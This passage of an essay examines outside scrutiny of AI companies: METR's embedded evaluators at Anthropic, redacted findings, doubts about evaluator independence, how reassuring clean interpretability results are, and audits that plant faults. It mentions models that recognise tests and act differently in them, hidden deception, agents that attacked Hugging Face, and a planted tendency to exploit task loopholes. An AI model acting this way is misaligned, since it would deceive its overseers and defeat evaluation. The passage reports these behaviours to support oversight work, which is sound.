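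Several groups now want outside reviewers to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. A company's own staff may already have used the model for months, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to alarms. It therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it has taken steps to become such an evaluator, but its reasons are good. They also bring Apollo, which specialises in deceptive AI, quite close to the critics' view that investigators should study a model and its setting together.

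Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of risk analysis.

Outside scrutiny can help before the reviewers start work. Anthropic found the first three of its hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, when it was collecting transcripts to share with METR and discovered a set the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

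Reviewers can get more access without the public getting more information. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

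The reason is plausible, because a published recipe for faster AI research would probably be used. But a company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors would also want to keep such a recipe secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Independent readers would be most useful when evidence is this hard to interpret, but they can't see it.

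In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that readers shouldn't have to rely on evaluators' judgement. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can interpret it. Competing companies could then copy safety methods that work, scientists who don't profit from faster progress could help set standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and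 which were too friendly to the companies. She concedes that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. The November assessment suggests that even a willing evaluator may fall far short of the openness she wants.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and isn't independent. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

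The complaint about friendship is serious, but METR's reviews in October and November were critical enough to suggest that its staff will publish unwelcome conclusions. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access over a harsh report, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator for writing one. Even if Anthropic never threatened to do so, METR would know that its future work depended on the company's goodwill.

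### Checking claims about a model's internals

Access to a model's internals is not enough for a company to determine whether its interpretability tools work. If the company examines those internals and finds no sign of deception, either there is none or the tools missed it.

How reassuring the result is depends on how often the tools would find a problem that was there. Suppose that before the examination there is a probability *p* that the model has a serious hidden fault. Suppose also that the tools detect such a fault with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result,

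probability of a fault = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If a model has a 10% chance of having a fault before it is examined, and the tools catch 90% of faults, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1%. If the tools catch only 30% of faults, the chance is still about 7%. When a company announces a clean result without estimating the share of faults its tools catch, the public has to guess the number that matters most in interpreting the result.

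One way to estimate *d* is to plant faults in a model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because the teams also had other methods. A better test would give the tools to only some of the teams.

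Outsiders could turn this exercise into an audit. An independent group would prepare a set of models, some with planted faults and some without, and the company's researchers would try to identify the faulty ones without knowing how many there were. Including sound models would penalise researchers who label every model faulty. The group would publish all the results, so that the company couldn't report only its successes. The audit would cost far less than examining every claim the company makes, and the company wouldn't have to reveal how it trains its best models.

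The main weakness of such an audit is that planted faults may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves. An engineer who trains a model to exploit a particular loophole may leave a clear and simple pattern, while a natural tendency to deceive might be spread across the network or appear only in rare situations. The audit would therefore tend to overestimate *d*. A failed audit would still count against the tools, and the public would learn something from it.

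Governments could require such audits and, unlike METR, insist on access. The United States has done some testing but has disclosed very little about it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that officials were still withholding details in early November. The public therefore has little way of knowing whether government testers look inside the models or what would make them object to a release.
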